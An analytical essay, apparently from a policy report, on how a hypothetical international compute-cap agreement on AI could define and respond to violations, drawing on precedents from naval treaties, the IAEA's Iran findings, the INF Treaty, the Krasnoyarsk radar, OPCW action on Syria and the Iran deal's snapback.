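A similar problem arose in 1936, when Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, an excess of about 27%, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. The US State Department had urged Britain to invoke Article 21 instead of negotiating an informal exception, and had reserved the right to keep more destroyers too. The American ambassador in London, Bingham, reported that Japan's reply included keeping 15,598 tons of old submarines that it was supposed to scrap. That was about 30% above Japan's submarine limit of 52,700 tons, roughly in proportion to Britain's excess but in the wrong kind of ship.

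In December, Japan offered to invoke Article 21 itself. The article required new ship construction by an outside power, but Japan named no such ships and cited the needs of national defense "in the present international situation." A memorandum by Turner and Dooman, two State Department officials, records the American reply that Japan could be the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it used Article 21. The United States had insisted on the procedure but largely given up the requirement of construction by an outside power. The concession mattered little by then because the treaty's tonnage limits expired at the end of the month.

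The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty, reproduced in full in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a caliber of 14 inches, with a different escape clause for each limit.

The 1936 London naval treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted it by April 1, 1937. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose without anyone having to make a judgment. But Britain had needed to order guns for its next battleships by late 1936, according to a history on the website Navy General Board, so it ended up with five ships carrying 14-inch guns. The United States was on a later schedule and could switch to the larger guns. Although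 the rule was clear, it did the most harm to Britain, which had planned early to comply.

Under Article 25, if an outside power authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits, each party could depart from those limits, including the one on tonnage, as far as it judged necessary for its security. It had to notify the other parties, and they would then consult on keeping the departures small. After three months, each party could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

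The parties used this clause in 1938. They had heard reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and on February 12 Japan refused to reveal its plans, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*. In a telegram to London on March 8, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outside power had built or even authorized an oversized ship. He thought Article 26, a looser clause about other changes of circumstance, would be legally safer, although its text mentions departures only from a country's annual building program. In a later telegram he accepted Article 25 and proposed citing Japan's refusal as the reason.

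Britain argued in the same way. In its note, as summarized in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain said that Japan had declined to give assurances that the reports were unfounded, so Britain had no alternative but to treat them as substantially correct. Japan was not a party to the treaty and had no duty to give such assurances. It justified its refusal by saying that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy. France was more cautious and declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit.

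On June 30 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hull had wanted no upper limit. Britain had wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships, and it told the other naval powers that it would stay at 40,000 for the present (Hansard (1938)). This episode is probably the best argument for an escalator clause. The parties had lost confidence in the old limit, but because they had to consult, they agreed on a higher one instead of abandoning limits.

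The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and it displaced more than 60,000 tons. British and American officials had believed that Japan's new ships would be at least 43,000 tons. The parties had invoked the clause without proof and had chosen a new limit far below the ship's actual size.

Once a party has invoked an escalator clause, it is fairly easy to decide what the other parties may do. They are more likely to dispute whether the rival has built anything and what counts as matching it. A rival can avoid triggering the clause by building ships it does not cover. Under Article 25, for instance, an outside power could build any number of 35,000-ton battleships. The clause also had no way to restore the limits, since the right to depart from them lasted for the rest of the treaty's term.

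### Leaving the term open

Under Article XII of the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors calls on a state to remedy any "non-compliance" that the board finds, and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Nobody has defined non-compliance, and the statute contains no test for it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also left "significant non-performance", the trigger for restoring sanctions, undefined.

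The agency does have precise figures for planning inspections. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The agency wants to notice in time if that much material goes missing, but the figures do not define a violation. A state that secretly removed 7 kilograms of plutonium would still have broken its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects its nuclear material.

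The board can also find non-compliance over amounts too small to see. It did so for Iran on June 12, 2025, in a case that began with uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. In the preamble to its resolution, IAEA (2025), the board listed five earlier resolutions since 2020 and accused Iran of impeding verification, "sanitizing locations" and failing to explain the particles credibly. It found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time constituted non-compliance, according to the text quoted in Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*.

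UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025) reported that 19 members voted in favor, three voted against and 11 abstained. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed. The agency estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or more than ten significant quantities. By June 2026 Iran still had not told the agency what had happened to this material, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Later that year the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. But the underlying finding still concerned the unexplained traces, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security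 Council*. The formal violation was therefore largely separate from the most dangerous material.

Leaving "non-compliance" undefined lets a board judge a whole pattern of conduct. None of Iran's late or unconvincing answers would have been enough by itself, and a state cannot calculate how much evasion is allowed. But similar cases may end differently. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and, years earlier, separated less than a gram of plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated with the investigation and had powerful friends on the board, and without a definition it is hard to tell which mattered more.

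A state can stay below an open threshold by influencing the people who apply it. For example, it might answer one old question shortly before each board meeting, so that some members think it is finally cooperating and prefer to wait.

### Four clauses for the example agreement

A clause that names essential provisions could follow the EU-UK model fairly closely:

> The cap on training runs and the duties to register data centers, declare chips and training runs, and admit inspectors are essential elements of this agreement. If a party seriously and substantially fails to perform one of them, any other party may suspend the agreement, in proportion to the failure, seven days after requesting a meeting of the parties.

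The declaration that arrived three weeks late would not be a serious failure, but B's year-long refusal to declare a data center probably would. The EU-UK agreement's 30-day wait would be too long here, because B could finish its run at ten times the cap in 29 days. The parties would still argue about what counts as "serious". For example, B might admit inspectors to nine buildings out of ten and say that its refusal at the tenth was a misunderstanding.

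A threshold based on quantity could cover chips in data centers too small to register:

> A party may withdraw on 30 days' notice if another party connects AI chips outside its registered data centers into a network with the computing power of 1,000 H100 chips or more.

A lower chip threshold gives inspectors much more time to catch a cheater. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s reach the cap in about 29 days. If the threshold were 10,000, a cheater could stay below it with 9,000 chips and need only three more days. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. Even under a threshold of 1,000, B could build ten separate networks of 900 chips and try to combine their work. A percentage threshold would work badly because 5% of all regulated chips is a sixth of what B has but ten times what a typical small party has.

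The naval treaties suggest a matching right:

> If any state conducts a training run above the cap, each party may conduct one run of up to the same size after 14 days of consultation. During the consultation, the parties shall try to agree on a lower figure.

After B's run of 10^26 operations, A could train an equally large model without leaving the agreement, and a limit would remain in place. But the other 38 parties would gain the same right, so one forbidden model could lead to as many as 39 more, although few of the small parties could afford one. That might be tolerable if A mainly fears falling behind B, but if the models themselves are dangerous, the clause would increase the danger by allowing more of them. B could also train many models just under the cap without triggering the clause, and the others would gain no right to respond.

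An open clause would be the shortest:

> The parties may find that a party is in non-compliance with this agreement, call on it to correct this, and suspend its rights under the agreement until it does.

This could cover B's ten networks of 900 chips, or a series of runs, each just under the cap, whose results B's developers merge into one model. It could also cover the late declaration, if enough governments were annoyed with the state that sent it. The 38 smaller parties, which together hold a fifth of the chips, might claim the power to make such a finding against A or B.

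## Who may declare a violation, and what a declaration does

No authority has a general power to decide whether a state has violated a treaty. If both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction, the court can decide, and the parties to a treaty can also set up their own body to do so. The example agreement provides for neither. If State A suspects State B of exceeding the cap, A and the other 38 parties must each decide for themselves whether B has done so.

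### Self-judgment

The *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), an arbitration over Pan Am's flights to Paris, held that states may judge for themselves whether another state has violated an obligation, and may take countermeasures when, "in one State's view", it has.

This allows a state to act before anyone has ruled, but it doesn't protect a state that turns out to be wrong. The International Law Commission warns in its commentary on state responsibility that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The United States had acted on its own reading of the air treaty, and the arbitrators happened to agree with that reading.

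According to the arbitrators, a state may start countermeasures during negotiations, but it must do everything it can to speed up arbitration. It loses the right to countermeasures once a tribunal can order temporary measures that would achieve the same aim. The arbitrators thought governments would accept arbitration more readily if they could keep their leverage until it began. They also called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" and warned of escalation.

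Letting each party judge violations for itself favors powerful states. When the commission was drafting its rules on countermeasures, many members from developing countries feared that strong states would use countermeasures to pressure weak ones. In the example agreement, A can threaten to answer B's violation by building a huge model of its own. A party with half a percent of the chips has the same right to judge B, but B has much less reason to care about that party's judgment.

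A state's declaration that another has violated the agreement binds nobody else, but it can still have legal effects. It gives the accused state notice of what to correct and may start a waiting period. It also protects the accuser's rights. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can no longer invoke a material breach if it learned the facts and then acted as though it accepted that the treaty would stay in force. A government that discovers a violation and keeps quiet for years, perhaps to protect a spy, may lose the right to respond to it under Article 60.

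### Notice, objection and settlement

Under Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty over an alleged violation must first notify the other parties in writing, stating what it proposes to do and why. They normally have at least three months to object. If none does, the state may carry out the measure by sending them a further document. It can cancel its notice at any time before the measure takes effect, which lets it offer to withdraw the notice if the violator complies.

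If any party objects, as the accused almost certainly will, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they have not reached one within 12 months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators, and these four choose a fifth. The five hear both sides and have a year to report, but neither side has to accept their conclusions.

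The process can take more than two years, while B's run at ten times the cap takes 29 days. The exception for "special urgency" shortens only the wait for objections. The text doesn't specify what a state may do if conciliation fails. A state that has never sent a notice may still send one after another party accuses it of not performing the treaty. A could therefore exceed the cap secretly and raise B's violations only after being caught, although a late notice probably would not excuse what A had already done.

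Courts have disagreed about how much of this procedure is customary law, which matters for countries such as the United States that never ratified the convention. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Hungary had given Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their treaty on the Danube dams. Both sides agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least "generally reflect" customary law. The court connected the articles to the duty to act in good faith and quoted its earlier view that the right length of notice depends on the case.

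A year later the European Court of Justice went further in the other direction, ruling that the "specific procedural requirements" in Article 65 were not customary law. The European Community had suspended trade concessions for Yugoslavia in November 1991, as civil war broke the country apart. A German importer of Yugoslav wine argued that the Community had skipped the article's notice and waiting period. The case concerned a fundamental change of circumstances, not a breach, but the same procedure applies to both.

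The best reading is probably that custom requires a state to give notice and make a genuine attempt at settlement, but does not fix the wait at three months. On that reading, the two decisions are compatible. Compulsory conciliation comes from Article 66 of the convention, a treaty rule that binds only states that have accepted it. China rejected the article when it joined the convention, so neither Beijing nor Washington would have to take part.

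A notice can also come too early, as Hungary's did. Fleischhauer (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, argued that it should have taken effect once Czechoslovakia dammed the river in October 1992. Hungary could have withdrawn the notice and sent an identical one that day, so he called ignoring the first one "an extraordinary formalism". His rule would help A, which could give notice when B finished a suspiciously large data center and suspend the agreement as soon as a run passed the cap. Under the majority's rule, the notice period can't start until B has violated the agreement.

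### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned U.S. and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). The parties could discuss suspected violations in a joint commission, but the commission could not rule on them. Their right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001.

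In 2013, American officials raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile. In July 2014, the State Department publicly found that Russia was violating the INF Treaty. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and Russian officials complained that they could not tell which missile the Americans meant. The White House (2019) counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, none of which changed Russia's position.

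The two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly hidden the missile's range. By his account, Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Together, the tests allegedly gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Coats released no flight data, but the United States showed more of its evidence to its allies, and the Dutch government said that its own intelligence confirmed the violation.

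Russia denied the accusation. In January 2019 its Defense Ministry showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow, and said that the 9M729 could fly at most 480 kilometers. The United States and several allies did not attend. The display proved little, because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. The public could not check Coats's account either, so most people had to decide which government to trust.

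Russia also accused the United States of violations. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the United States had been in breach since 1999 by testing armed drones with the same characteristics as banned cruise missiles, according to the American Society of International Law (2019). Russia objected to launchers at an American missile-defense base in Romania, which it said could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States rejected all these charges. The complaint about the launchers was perhaps the strongest, because 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family, the Mk-41. American officials maintained that the launchers in Romania could not do this.

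President Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did not declare Russia in material breach until December 4, when he gave it 60 days to cure the breach. According to the White House, Trump granted the 60 days after consulting Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany and other allies. Since Trump had already announced the withdrawal, the delay probably did more to win over the allies than to change Russia's behavior. The October announcement had reportedly dismayed European governments, but by February 2019 NATO fully supported the withdrawal. Trump had also complained that the treaty did not bind China. A government with a good legal ground for leaving a treaty may still be leaving mainly for another reason.

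### Two legal grounds on one day

On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended the treaty and gave notice of withdrawal, each on a different legal ground. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) quotes the State Department's explanation. The suspension took effect immediately and relied on customary law, which allows suspension in response to a material breach. The withdrawal relied on the treaty's supreme-interests clause, Article XV, which required six months' notice.

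The suspension was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach. If the 9M729 could fly no more than 480 kilometers, the United States broke the treaty by suspending it. The withdrawal needed much less proof, because Article XV left the judgment to the party that wanted to withdraw. It would probably have been valid even if the United States had misjudged the missile.

The 60 days were shorter than the three months in Article 65. The United States could answer that it had been objecting for more than five years and that customary law sets no fixed period. Other Soviet successor states had also inherited the treaty along with Russia, so Article 60's stricter rules for treaties with several parties may have applied. The United States notified these states too, but does not seem to have explained how its suspension affected them.

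The suspension had a drawback for the accuser, because suspending a treaty releases the violator too. The United States was still demanding that Russia destroy its missiles, but it had arguably just freed Russia from the duty to do so. President Vladimir Putin announced the same day that Russia was also suspending the treaty.

The United States gained little from the early release. When the withdrawal took effect on August 2, Esper said in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) that American missile programs were still in their early stages because the country had complied until then. According to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* (2019), Russia had reportedly already deployed four battalions with just under 100 missiles. Stephen Rademaker, a former US official, had warned Congress in 2014 that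 Russia might welcome an American decision to end the treaty and would see it as a reward.

In place of the treaty, Putin then pledged that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections. NATO would have checked that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia would have inspected the American launchers in Romania and Poland.

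On August 4, 2025, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its pledge. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that the Foreign Ministry cited the American Typhon launcher, which the US Army had taken to the Philippines and Australia for exercises. It is debatable whether sending a launcher for an exercise counts as a deployment, but Russia had written the condition and was the only judge of whether it still held. By then Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

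Stronger public evidence about the 9M729 appeared only in October 2025, more than six years after the treaty had ended. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, and Reuters reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If that is right, the American accusation was correct and Russia's figure was false.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

An earlier American accusation ended much better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles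 Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and made counter-charges about an American radar in Greenland. But in an internal note, the Soviet arms-control official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna pointed in a direction the treaty did not allow (Katayev 1986).

The United States called the radar a violation for years but never formally declared a material breach. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned only that the United States would "have to consider" doing so. Such a declaration would have helped establish a legal basis for abandoning the treaty. Instead, the United States stayed in the treaty and refused to conclude new agreements on nuclear and space weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar rather than just freezing its construction.

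Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted those agreements. In September 1989 his government agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally. In October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

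The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon compares the two cases in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) and thinks Moscow used a weak cover story both times. The Soviet military chose Krasnoyarsk largely to save money, because building at a permitted site in the far north would have been extremely difficult. So the American finding was correct, even though the worst suspicion, that the radar was meant to direct a nationwide missile defense, was probably wrong.

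The radar charge was much easier to believe than the missile charge. The building was visible to satellites, and its position and direction violated the treaty whatever its purpose. Prominent supporters of arms control, such as the former diplomat George Kennan and former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, called it a violation in 1984, even though they often criticized the Reagan administration. The threat behind the radar charge was also better, because Gorbachev could still gain something by admitting the violation, whereas Trump had already said that the United States was leaving by the time Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply.

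A compute cap would produce both kinds of dispute. An unregistered data center is like the radar, since other countries may be able to photograph it. The number of operations in a training run is more like the range of the 9M729, which a photograph would not show.

### The Security Council and Iraq

The UN Security Council can make findings that bind every member of the United Nations. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any work on nuclear weapons, and to admit inspectors. That August, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" for hiding parts of its programs. The Council borrowed the term from treaty law, although Iraq's duties came from a resolution.

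The Council used the same words in Resolution 1441, which all 15 members supported on November 8, 2002. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", but gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and 30 days to declare its weapons programs. False statements in that declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Inspectors would report any obstruction to the Council, which would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

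The members had agreed on a text but disagreed about what it allowed. The United States and Britain relied on Resolution 678 of 1990, which had authorized force against Iraq. In their view, the ceasefire had only suspended this authority, and a material breach revived it. France, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the new resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning that a further breach would not by itself permit an attack.

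Each side could point to the wording. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, noted that the Council only had to "consider" the situation, though its members could have written that it must decide what to do. Opponents asked why anyone would have insisted on another meeting if it could not affect the outcome. More fundamentally, the sides disagreed about whether Iraq had made its ceasefire promises to the Council or to the coalition. If to the Council, only the Council could release anyone from the ceasefire, but if to the coalition, each coalition member might judge for itself.

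On March 7, 2003, Goldsmith advised privately that a second resolution was the safest legal course, though one could reasonably argue that force was lawful without it. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution but gave up for lack of support, and the invasion began on March 20. Most international lawyers think it was unlawful. Iraq had violated its duties, for example by building missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that Washington and London had described did not exist.

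The Council's authority made its finding of breach hard to dispute, and governments argued about the consequences instead. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it named a body to find violations but did not say what the parties may do after a finding.

### The vote on Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined the convention in 2013 and promised to destroy its arsenal, but chemical attacks continued. At first, a joint UN and OPCW team investigated who was responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council extension of the team's mandate.

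In June 2018 the convention's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, but Syria did not.

On April 21, 2021, the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and to hold office in the organization. This was the first time they had taken this step against any member, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reported that 87 states voted in favor, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. The motion needed a two-thirds majority and passed only because abstentions did not count.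 Counting them would have reduced the share in favor from 85% to 64%.

Russia complained in the Security Council that the vote broke with a long practice of deciding by consensus, according to a United Nations meeting summary. But under a consensus rule, Syria or any state friendly to it could have blocked the finding.

The penalty was mild. Syria remained bound by all its duties under the convention, so the penalty did not risk releasing a violator from the ban. The members could not expel Syria, as Syria Direct explained. They could recommend that states take collective measures against it, or bring the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but Russia or China could veto any further sanction in the Security Council. The OPCW never accepted the Assad government's declaration of its weapons as complete, and that government fell in December 2024 for unrelated reasons.

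### Russia's biological weapons complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no organization like the OPCW. Article VI lets a party take a complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in October 2022, some months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it and said the laboratories did ordinary public-health research. The parties to the convention discussed the charge in Geneva that September without agreeing on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate.

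On November 2, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favor, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto.

Most governments did not find the charge credible, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such weapons program. But the Council's refusal to investigate did little to clear the accused, because the United States could have vetoed an investigation even if the complaint against it had been well founded. Russia still repeats the charge, and no international inspectors have examined it under the convention.

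### Speed, credibility and blocking

| Decider | Time taken | Result | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Krasnoyarsk radar | About a year and a half from discovery to a firm public finding | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 | Nobody |
| United States, 9M729 missile | About a year from raising it with Russia to a public finding | Allies agreed, Russia denied it | Nobody |
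| Security Council, Iraq in 1991 | About four months from the ceasefire terms | Widely accepted | Any permanent member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention members, Syria | Four years from the attacks to the vote | Accepted by most states that voted | Just over a third of those voting yes or no |
| Security Council, biological weapons complaint | Nine days from complaint to vote | No finding | Any permanent member, or seven members withholding support |

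The Security Council was the fastest both to make a finding and to refuse one, because its speed depends mostly on whether its powerful members already agree. It would be poorly suited to judging violations of a treaty that limits the United States and China, since each could veto any finding against itself. No one can block a single government from declaring a violation, but it may take a year to do so publicly, and its finding does not bind anyone else.

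Whether a finding of violation was believed depended less on what kind of body made it than on whether people with no stake in the accusation could check it. Satellite pictures and the agreement of the administration's critics made the radar finding convincing, and the OPCW's investigators did not work for any of the accusing governments.

The OPCW's method suits the example agreement best, but it would need to be much faster. If all 40 parties voted yes or no, a two-thirds majority would take 27 votes. If 15 of them abstained, 17 would be enough. A and B might well refuse to let countries with so few chips judge them, and ask instead for votes in proportion to chips. A could then block any finding with its 50% of the votes, and B could block one with the help of seven small parties.

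Barring the accused state from voting would let A find B in violation alone, because A would hold about 71% of the chips left in the count. The parties could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of the remaining states as well as two-thirds of the remaining chips. Neither A nor B could then block a finding against itself, but each could still block a finding against the other. The two could therefore agree to overlook each other's violations, and the 38 smaller parties could not overrule them.

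## How sanctions returned automatically under the Iran nuclear deal

When a penalty needs a vote, the violator's allies may be able to block it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent this with snapback, a procedure in which the penalty returns after a complaint unless a vote stops it.

Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending six earlier resolutions against Iran. According to Just Security, the negotiating powers worried that if Iran later cheated, one of the Council's five permanent members would veto new sanctions.

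### The reversed veto

Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, quote the two paragraphs of the resolution that create snapback. It has three steps:

1. A participant notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
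3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Normally, a government that wants sanctions needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto. Under snapback, the governments that want to keep sanctions lifted need the nine votes, and any permanent member can veto the relief. Britain, for example, could file a complaint and then veto the draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Germany could also file a complaint, but it has no veto, so sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed the draft or fewer than nine members voted for it.

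Since "significant non-performance" has no definition and nobody has to confirm the complaint, the complainant's belief is enough to start the 30 days.

The deal has a slower procedure for disputes. Under its paragraph 36, a complainant first goes to the Joint Commission, where all participants meet. Foreign ministers and an advisory board may then consider the matter, and each stage has a limit of 15 days unless the participants extend it. The last step is to notify the Council. But the resolution does not expressly require the earlier steps for a notification to be valid, and this later became a major point of dispute.

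Snapback was also one-sided, because any participant could complain about any other but only the sanctions on Iran could return. Iran would therefore have gained nothing from using it when the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Instead, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019.

### The American attempt in 2020

In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October. Two members voted in favor, two voted against, and 11 abstained. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

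Most governments answered that the United States had no standing, or right to complain, because it had left the deal. The United States replied that Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. This argument had some basis, since nobody had amended the list. But *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021) points out that President Trump's memorandum ordering the withdrawal contained the phrase "Ending United States Participation". Only the Dominican Republic supported the United States. Thirteen of the 15 Council members wrote to the Council's president that the United States could not use the procedure, according to USIP (2020).

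The Council's president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, said he was not in a position to take further action, and the Council never voted on a draft resolution. If the American notification was valid, this inaction should have brought the sanctions back, and on September 19 the United States announced that they had returned.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not proceed as if there were no uncertainty, according to CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*. His staff normally help set up the committees and expert panels that oversee sanctions, and publish the lists of targets. This time they did neither, and most governments carried on as before. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American letters.

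No court ruled on who was right. In practice, the Council's president and the UN staff handled the matter, although the resolution gives neither any power to judge a complaint.

### The European complaint in 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, were still in the deal, but their right to use snapback would expire on October 18, 2025, when the provisions of Resolution 2231 ended. That summer the E3 offered to extend the provisions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to negotiations, but Iran did not accept.

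On August 28 the E3 foreign ministers notified the Council. Their letter, in Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*, lists violations of the deal's own limits, so it did not depend on the IAEA board's June 2025 finding about undeclared sites. For example, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, but by May 2025 Iran was enriching it to 60%. Inspectors had measured most of the violations, so the governments argued less about Iran's conduct than about whether the E3 could complain.

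This time the Council completed the procedure. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, submitted the required draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On September 19 four members voted for it, nine voted against, and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it.

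Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, but the proposal failed on September 26 by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on September 28, when it was still September 27 in New York. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on missile technology, and the restored resolutions require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment.

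Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the three countries' envoys, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, declared that Resolution 2231 had ended, and with it the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. They also argued that the E3 lacked standing, for two reasons.

One objection was that the E3 had skipped steps in the paragraph 36 procedure. The E3 had started that procedure in January 2020, but the participants extended it without setting a deadline. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, writes that the Joint Commission never convened, but the E3's notification cites a meeting on February 26, 2020, and several later ones, including one of ministers. The notification mentions no opinion from the advisory board. Sedehi also points out that the E3 had once used the same argument against Iran, when Iran cited the American withdrawal as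 a reason for reducing its own compliance.

The other objection was that the E3 had broken the deal first, by complying with American sanctions instead of helping Iran to trade. In an earlier letter, the three governments had quoted the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, in which the court said that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. The E3 insisted they had kept their commitments.

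The E3 probably have the better case. The resolution requires a notification by a participant, and the E3 were participants. International courts have also been reluctant to reject a claim just because the claimant has misbehaved too. The complaint that the E3 skipped steps is harder to answer, because the resolution annexes the whole deal, and paragraph 36 of the deal puts notification after those steps. But it would be odd if Iran's supporters could block snapback by leaving a commission's work unfinished for five years.

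### Sanctions without a working committee

Snapback also revived the committee that oversees the sanctions. All 15 Council members sit on it, and it needs consensus even to adopt an agenda. Russia and China can therefore stop it from naming new targets or dealing with violations.

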